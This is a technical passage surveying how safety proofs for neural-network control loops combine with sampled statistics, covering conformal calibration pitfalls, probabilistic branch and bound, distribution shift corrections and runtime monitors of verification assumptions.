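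*Bridging Dimensions*, the earlier paper by Geng and colleagues, combines the guarantees for separate regions incorrectly. Its proof for several small networks takes the union of the events "the tube for region i is correct", which occurs if even one tube is correct, but the theorem needs all of them to be. The proof of its final safety theorem keeps the probability at 1 − α on the grounds that the regions are independent. But if each of the 64 pendulum tubes were independently correct with probability 0.95, the probability that all of them were correct would be 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%.

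Confidences combine by the union bound too. To have 95% confidence that all 16 cells have at least 99% coverage, each cell needs a confidence of about 99.7%. With the largest error as the bound, that takes 574 samples per cell, compared with 299 if there were only one cell.

### Why tuning on the calibration data breaks the guarantee

Conformal prediction assumes that a new error is equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration errors. Fitting the surrogate to the calibration data breaks this assumption. In the extreme case, a flexible surrogate passes through all 99 calibration samples. Its calibration errors are then all zero, so the bound is zero too, even though the surrogate still makes errors on new cases.

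Selecting the best of several results has a similar effect, even with new data each time. Suppose a team calibrates one fixed surrogate 20 times, on 99 new samples each time, and keeps the smallest bound. That bound covers less than 90% of new cases with probability

1 − (1 − 0.025)²⁰ ≈ 0.40,

compared with 0.025 for a single calibration. The same problem arises if the team retrains until the bound looks small enough, picks the partition with the tightest bounds, or lowers the coverage target until the proof succeeds.

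The simplest remedy is to fix the surrogate, the regions and the coverage target first, then calibrate once on fresh data. The 2025 method does this by choosing its regions and calibrating its bounds on separate trajectories. If the proof fails and the team retrains, it needs another fresh calibration set. It should also plan for repeated attempts, for example by allowing five and giving each a fifth of the permitted failure probability.

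Instead of using fresh data, the team can apply a correction if it lists all m candidates before looking at the calibration data. It calibrates each candidate with confidence 1 − β/m. By the union bound, all m coverages then hold together with confidence 1 − β, so the team can choose any candidate. For 95% coverage and 95% confidence, again with the largest error as the bound, choosing among 20 candidates takes 117 samples instead of 59, and choosing among a million takes 328. However, the genetic algorithm in the 2025 method uses the data to propose new candidates, so the list would have to include every partition the algorithm could propose.

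Full conformal prediction, which Lindemann and colleagues describe as an alternative, uses the same data for fitting and calibration. It refits the model for every possible outcome of the new case, which is impractical when each refit requires training a neural network.

Reversing the order also avoids the problem. The team first finds the largest error E for which the tool can prove safety, then samples random drives and counts how many have an error above E. If none of 59 random drives does, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95% of drives are safe. This is an ordinary test of a fixed hypothesis, because the team chose E without using the samples.

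Samples that only guide a proof need none of these precautions.

### Every initial state, a random one, or a proved probability

A claim that holds for every initial state also holds for a random one, whatever the distribution. But a claim that holds for a random initial state with 95% probability may not hold for a particular state. A third kind of claim is a proved bound on the probability of a violation, which a tool can derive without sampling if the distribution of the initial states is known.

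The scalar loop that halves its state can illustrate all three, with initial states drawn uniformly from [−1, 1].

| Kind of claim | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Every initial state | The next state is at most 0.75 | linear bounds with α = 0.5 |
| A random initial state | The next state is at most the 95th smallest of 99 sampled ones, with probability 95% | calibration data |
| A proved probability | The next state reaches 0.45 with probability between 3.9% and 6.3% | interval bounds on cells |

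Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compute bounds of the third kind for a network with random inputs. Let p be the probability that the network's output meets the requirement. Their algorithm starts with the whole input space, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 on p, and repeats four steps:

1. Take the parts of the input space with the highest probability.
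2. Bound the safety margin over each part, for example with linear bounds.
3. If the requirement certainly holds throughout a part, add that part's probability to the lower bound on p. If it certainly fails throughout, subtract that probability from the upper bound.
4. Split the remaining parts, and continue until the bounds on p settle the question.

Suppose the tool uses interval bounds on the halving loop, with cells of width 1/64. It proves that every cell up to 0.875 stays below 0.45 and that every cell from about 0.922 upward reaches 0.45, leaving three cells undecided. The probability of reaching 0.45 is therefore at least (1 − 0.922)/2 = 3.9% and at most (1 − 0.875)/2 = 6.25%, and the true value is 5%. With cells of width 1/1024, the bounds narrow to 4.9% and 5.1%.

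Random sampling can also give an interval for the probability. If 50 of 1,000 random simulations reach 0.45, a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3.7% to 6.5%. But about one in twenty such intervals misses the true probability, while the interval from branch and bound always contains the true probability under the given model and distribution.

Boetius and colleagues prove that their algorithm is sound whenever its bounds on the network are sound. It is also complete with suitable splitting rules, unless a probability or margin lies exactly on the threshold in a way that refinement can't resolve. On a benchmark based on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier sound tool. The algorithm must be able to calculate the exact probability of any box under the input distribution, as it can for a uniform distribution. A normal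 distribution with correlated variables also works, because the algorithm can treat the correlation as an extra linear layer in front of the network.

The algorithm analyzes a network rather than a feedback loop, but adding up the probability of the cells proved safe also works for a loop if a reachability tool bounds the trajectories from each cell. Even an unfinished proof is then useful. If the tool reaches its time limit after proving that cells containing 94% of the initial probability are safe, a random initial state is safe with probability at least 94%. This bound has no sampling error.

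### What the proved part still assumes

Every proof here concerns a mathematical model. For example, the model of the 2025 racing car assumes that the tyres don't slip. If the real car slides in the corner, it may leave the tube even when every perception error stays within its bound. The 95% refers only to the perception errors, so it doesn't include this risk.

A proof on paper uses exact arithmetic, but computers round. In exact arithmetic, the loop x⁺ = 2x − 1 stays at 1 if it starts there, but reaches 1.11 after 50 steps if it starts at 1 + 10⁻¹⁶. Standard double precision rounds 1 + 10⁻¹⁶ to 1, so a tool that ignores rounding computes an upper bound of 1, which falsely implies that the state stays below 1.1. In single precision, rounding errors near 1 are up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and 20 doublings turn such an error into 0.06. A sound implementation rounds every lower bound down and every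 upper bound up. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't address floating-point errors, so their intervals are guaranteed only in exact arithmetic.

The controller on the robot rounds its results too, so it differs slightly from the network in the proof. A tool can allow for this by adding a small disturbance to the control, provided it has a sound bound on the rounding error.

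The tool itself can be wrong. The gaps in soundness described earlier include the lost cell in the pseudocode of Xiang and colleagues, the solver tolerance that Fan and Mitra treated as an error bound, and the missing term between grid points in the work of Ajeyemi and colleagues. Because of these gaps, the published arguments don't fully support their verdicts, though the gaps don't show that any verdict is false.

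Testing the finished tube on fresh random trajectories, as suggested earlier for DryVR, checks it without relying on the proof. If the trajectories come from the physical system, the resulting coverage guarantee holds even if the model or the tool has a fault. The published coverage figures for the 2025 method don't provide this check. They are counts of trajectories whose perception errors stay within the bounds, which tests the sampled premise but could not reveal an error in the tube.

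### What each method allows us to claim

In the table below, "proved" means proved for the stated model, assuming that the arithmetic is exact or safely rounded and that the tool is correct. Where a paper's theorem is stronger than its argument supports, the last column gives the weaker claim that the argument does support.

| Method | Proved step | Sampled step | What is random | Permissible claim |
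|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided splitting (Xiang, Everett, Rober and their colleagues) | bounds on every cell | choice of cuts | nothing in the claim | Every trajectory from the initial set is safe. |
| Branch and bound with attacks | bounds on every part | candidate counterexamples | nothing in the claim | No input violates the requirement, or this one does. |
| Falsification before proof | the later verification, if it succeeds | search for a violation | nothing in the claim | This trajectory is a violation, or the search found none. |
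| Polynomial surrogates with a proved error (Sherlock) | error bound and reach tube | fit of the polynomial | nothing in the claim | Every trajectory of the original controller is safe. |
| Surrogate checked on a grid (Ajeyemi and colleagues) | surrogate's reach tube | largest error on the grid | nothing | The loop is safe if the error bound also holds between grid points. |
| Learned certificates (FOSSIL) | conditions at every state in the region | proposed certificate | nothing in the claim | The loop is safe for all time. |
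| Stored plans (SaGe-MP) | reach tube of each stored plan | plans from the generative model | which plans enter the library | Every stored plan is safe to follow. |
| Inner approximations (FABRIC) | forward check of each proposed box | proposed box | nothing in the claim | Every state in the box reaches the target. |
| Discrepancy from equations (C2E2) | tube around each validated simulation | none | nothing | Every trajectory from the initial set is safe. |
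| Fitted discrepancy (DryVR) | safety, given a true discrepancy function | growth of distances | simulated trajectories | The system is safe if the fitted bound holds for all relevant pairs. |
| Random hulls (randUP) | convergence as samples increase | the hull itself | initial states, parameters and disturbances | The simulated states are reachable, and the hull may miss others. |
| Image controller replaced by small networks (Geng and colleagues, *Bridging Dimensions*) | small networks' reach tubes | difference between controllers | calibration data and a new initial state | A random trajectory stays in the widened tube with probability at least 95%, if calibration used fresh data. |
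| Learned trajectory map (Hashemi and colleagues) | set of all predictions | prediction error | calibration data and a new trajectory | A random trajectory stays in the widened set with the stated probability. |
| Tolerable perception errors (Hsieh and colleagues) | safety for all estimates in the sets | share of test estimates in the sets | state and environment of a test image | The loop is safe on any drive whose estimates all fall in the sets. |
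| Learned image generator (Katz and colleagues) | safety for all generated images | training of the generator | nothing in the claim | The loop is safe for every image the generator can produce. |
| Regional perception errors (Geng and colleagues, 2025) | reach tube under the error bounds | error bound in each region | calibration data and a new trajectory | A random trajectory stays in the tube with probability at least 95%. |
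| Interval probabilities (Peper and colleagues) | lowest success probability in the abstract model | frequency of each estimate | the data, then a new trajectory | With the stated confidence, a random trajectory succeeds with at least the computed probability, if the abstraction contains the real loop. |
| Known scene geometry (Estornell and colleagues) | pixel bounds and reach tube | candidate pixel bounds | nothing in the claim | Every trajectory is safe if the scene description is exact. |
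| Probabilistic branch and bound (Boetius and colleagues) | lower and upper bounds on a probability | none | input, with a known distribution | Under this distribution, the probability lies between the two bounds. |

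## What happens to the claim when deployment differs from the sampled conditions?

The previous section's robot has a safety proof that covers the 95% of drives with camera errors below 0.1. Suppose one in ten of the calibration drives were at night. Errors above 0.1 occurred on 1% of the day drives and 41% of the night drives, which is 5% overall. If half of the robot's drives after deployment are at night, 21% of its drives will have an error above 0.1. The proof is still valid, but it now covers only 79% of drives.

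Calibration can go out of date when the controller changes, even if the camera and the lighting stay the same. Suppose each image from a blurry stretch of corridor has a 1% chance of an error above 0.1, independently of the others. With a controller that crosses the stretch in two steps, the error exceeds that bound on about 2% of drives. With one that takes ten steps, the figure is almost 10%.

A new controller needs a new proof as well as new data. The proof also doesn't apply if the robot starts outside the initial set or its motion no longer follows the plant's equations. Hashemi and colleagues use a learned trajectory map that contains no plant equations, so a difference between the simulator and the plant appears as a larger prediction error. That error affects the sampled part of the argument.

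### Calibrating for a shift of known size

Robust conformal prediction assumes that the new distribution lies within a stated distance of the old one, and raises the calibration level to compensate. The simplest distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If it is at most τ, then for every event E,

P_new(E) ≥ P_old(E) − τ.

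If deployment changes the probability that an error stays within its bound by at most 0.03, a bound calibrated at 0.98 still holds with probability at least 0.98 − 0.03 = 0.95. With 99 calibration samples, the team sets the bound at the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th.

The next table applies this to a target of 95%. The last column compares the bound with the bound without shift, assuming a single error normally distributed around zero.

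| Largest shift | Calibration level | Fewest samples | Relative size of bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 19 | 1 |
| 0.03 | 98% | 49 | 1.19 |
| 0.04 | 99% | 99 | 1.31 |
| 0.05 | 100% | no number is enough | infinite |

At a shift of 0.05 the method fails, because the new distribution could give 5% of drives arbitrarily large errors.

The correction counts every drive that the shift adds as a failure. In the night example, the distance between the two distributions of drives can be as large as 0.4, so the guarantee falls from 95% to 55%, although the true figure is 79%. The team can instead bound the shift in the errors alone, which is never larger than the shift in whole trajectories and may be much smaller.

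### How the correction performed in tests

Hashemi and colleagues tested the correction by raising the variance of the simulator noise after calibration, by a factor of 1.8 or 2.2 for a quadcopter and about 1.9 for an unstable oscillator. The last two columns show how often the error bound held on 300,000 trajectories from the changed simulator.

| System | Assumed limit on shift | Estimated shift | Target | Without correction | With correction |
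|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 0.15 | 0.145 | 80% | 70.9% | 88.6% |
| Quadcopter, more noise | 0.25 | 0.240 | 70% | 49.6% | 80.5% |
| Oscillator | 0.225 | 0.209 | 77% | 55.7% | 95.9% |

The bounds fall short of their targets by 9 to 21 percentage points without the correction and exceed them by 9 to 19 points with it. The targets are low because the shifts are large. With a shift of 0.25, no method based on this inequality can guarantee more than 75%.

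On the oscillator, a bound calibrated at 77% lost about 21 percentage points under the new noise, nearly the full size of the shift. The corrected bound, calibrated at 99.5%, lost less than 4. The excess arises because the stronger noise moved many moderate errors past the lower bound but few past the higher one. A different shift of the same size could put all the extra errors beyond the higher bound, so the correction has to allow for that.

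The quadcopter's final set contained all 10,000 test trajectories even without the correction, because its reachability analysis was loose enough to make up for an error bound that was too small. The oscillator's uncorrected set contained only 56.5% of trajectories. The oscillator started from a tiny box and the tool computed the network's outputs exactly, so the analysis had little looseness to make up for the error bound.

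The published tables give coverage but not the extra width. For a single normally distributed error, raising coverage from 77% to 99.5% makes the bound 2.3 times as large. The factor is usually smaller when the score is the maximum of many errors, as it is here.

In *PCA-DDReach*, Hashemi and colleagues apply the same correction to the 27-dimensional powertrain. They increase the covariance of the noise by 20%, for which 0.04 is a valid limit on the shift, and aim for 95% coverage. Their formula for the rank with L calibration samples is

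⌈(L + 1)(1 + 1/L)(0.95 + τ)⌉.

The factor 1 + 1/L comes from a theorem that covers many kinds of distance. The subtraction above shows that the factor is unnecessary for total variation, but it makes little difference when there are many samples. For L = 10,000, the rank is 9,902, compared with 9,501 for ordinary conformal prediction, so the 98 largest errors may exceed the bound instead of the 499 largest.

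The correction enlarges all the tilted error boxes by the same factor, so tighter boxes grow less in absolute terms. This should offset some of the lost tightness, but the comparison with the 2024 method doesn't show how much, because it covers only a quadcopter with no shift in conditions.

### Testing an old abstraction in a new environment

Peper and colleagues collect data in the new environment and check whether the old abstraction still describes it, without assuming a limit on the shift. For each tile of the state space, the abstraction gives an interval for the probability of every possible estimate (see the section on camera-based loops). They check one tile at a time.

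1. Begin with a uniform belief about the tile's true probabilities, which amounts to counting every estimate once.
2. Add the counts from the new environment. This gives a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each combination of probabilities now is.
3. Draw many combinations from this distribution and record the share that lie inside all the tile's intervals.

Suppose one estimate for a tile had an interval of 6% to 15%, and the other estimates are grouped together. If that estimate appears in 20 of 200 new images, about 96% of the draws lie inside the interval. The share falls to just under half at 30 of 200 and about 2% at 40 of 200.

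The intended conclusion is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system in the new environment succeeds on a random trajectory with probability at least 1 − β. The model checker has already computed 1 − β from the old abstraction. The confidence 1 − γ is a degree of belief about the new environment, given the new data and the uniform prior. However, the theorem states 1 − γ as a probability over the draw of the new data, which is a different quantity.

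The conclusion also needs every tile's probabilities to lie inside their intervals at once. Peper and colleagues report the median confidence over the tiles because tiles with little data lower the minimum. A median of 0.78 means that half the tiles have a confidence of at least 0.78, but it doesn't show how low the worst ones are. Even the minimum would overstate the confidence that all the tiles fit. The test treats the tiles as independent, so that confidence is the product of the individual confidences, which is practically zero for 576 tiles at 0.78 each.

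The median can still serve as a warning. In the waypoint experiment, it was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four datasets from the original environment, and 0.0000 for all ten environments with a biased position estimate. But these biases were at least 2.45 units, larger than the goal's radius of 2, and they cut the success rate from 100% to about 50% or less. The comparison leaves out smaller biases because the researchers could not conclusively label those environments as inside or outside the abstraction. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the test detects a moderate shift. For the mountain car, the researchers validated the abstraction only on new data from the original environment.

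### Monitoring the verified assumptions

A test before deployment can't detect glare that appears a month later, so a runtime monitor checks whether the proof's assumptions still hold while the system operates. Assumptions about perception errors are difficult to check because the robot has no access to its true state.

It can check whether successive estimates agree with its own motion. In the corridor example, the plant is x⁺ = x + u and the camera's estimate is z = x + v, where v is the error. Then

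z_{t+1} − z_t − u_t = v_{t+1} − v_t.

If both errors are at most 0.1 in size, the left-hand side lies between −0.2 and 0.2. A value of 0.3 therefore proves that at least one error exceeded 0.1, provided the plant equation is exact. But if a camera is wrong by 0.4 in the same direction at every step, the value is zero and the monitor raises no alarm.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, combine several imperfect monitors into one estimate of the probability that the proof applies. First they split the space of initial states and model parameters into boxes, optionally use simulations to discard unsafe ones, and try to verify the rest. The boxes that pass form the verified region. They then build two monitors:

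- The state monitor keeps a large set of guesses about the unknown state or parameters, and gives more weight to those that fit the sensor readings. Its output is the share of the weight inside the verified region.
- The model monitor tests whether the verified model, with any permitted parameters, can explain the last few readings.

Ruchkin and colleagues adjust each monitor on recorded runs so that, ideally, its assumption holds in 80% of the cases where the output is 0.8. If two monitors output 0.9 and 0.8 and their assumptions are independent, both assumptions hold with probability 0.72. Without independence, the union bound gives at least 0.70. The product is too high when the assumptions tend to fail on different runs. If a shared cause tends to make them fail on the same runs, the chance that both hold rises towards 0.8, so 0.72 is conservative. This is the opposite of what Ruchkin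 and colleagues warn, which is that assuming independence may not be conservative if the two assumptions can fail from a shared cause.

They tested this on a mountain car and on a simulated underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen safe case a higher value than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so random guessing would score 0.5. "Overstatement" is the largest amount by which the confidence exceeded the observed rate of safety in any of ten confidence bands.

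| Monitor | Car: ranking | Car: overstatement | Vehicle: ranking | Vehicle: overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Model | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Product squared | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | −0.04 |

The product of the two monitors' outputs predicts safety better than either monitor alone. The average is prone to overstatement because a high value can offset a low one. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, although the two assumptions can hold together at most 10% of the time. Squaring the product makes it more cautious on the vehicle but hardly changes the overstatement on the car.

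The product can't serve as a safety guarantee when it overstates by 18 points, but it can still give an early warning. A warning helps only if there is still time to switch to a backup controller or ask a person to take over. Some alarms will be unnecessary, because a failed assumption doesn't always lead to a violation. When an assumption had failed, 18% of the car's runs and 6% of the vehicle's were still safe.

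The monitors' probabilities also depend on the sampled conditions. In the vehicle tests, a fin got stuck with a probability of 33%. Suppose a monitor reading means a 50% chance of a stuck fin in those tests. If fins stick on only 1% of real missions, the same reading means about a 2% chance. If they stick on two thirds of missions, it means an 80% chance, and a monitor calibrated on the tests would be far too confident that the fin is working.

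### What if nobody knows the size of the shift?

Robust calibration requires knowing how far the new error distribution is from the old one, rather than the new distribution itself. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that this distance is usually unknown in advance, and they used 300,000 trajectories to estimate it. Their calibration sets for the shifted cases had only 10,000 trajectories, so a team with 300,000 from the real system could calibrate on those directly and wouldn't need the correction.

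A team can test whether an explicit bound still holds in deployment. If at most 5% of drives should have an error above 0.1, the team can make 100 drives in the new conditions with an extra sensor that measures the true error. Twelve or more violations would occur less than 1% of the time if the 5% limit still held, so that many would be strong evidence of a shift. Smaller changes are easy to miss. If the true rate has risen to 8%, a test that raises an alarm at ten violations will detect the change only about 28% of the time.

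This reply works well for changes that the team can reproduce and measure, such as a new camera or a different warehouse, but less well for conditions that nobody has driven in yet. Test drives in summer can't establish a limit on the shift that snow will cause, and a monitor helps only if it can detect how snow changes the readings. For such conditions, a limit of 0.03 is an assumption.

The team can at least show how the claim depends on the assumed limit on the shift. A bound calibrated at 98% supports a claim of 95% if the shift is at most 0.03, 88% if it is at most 0.10, and 68% if it is at most 0.30. A reader who doubts the 0.03 limit can choose another without repeating the proof or the calibration.
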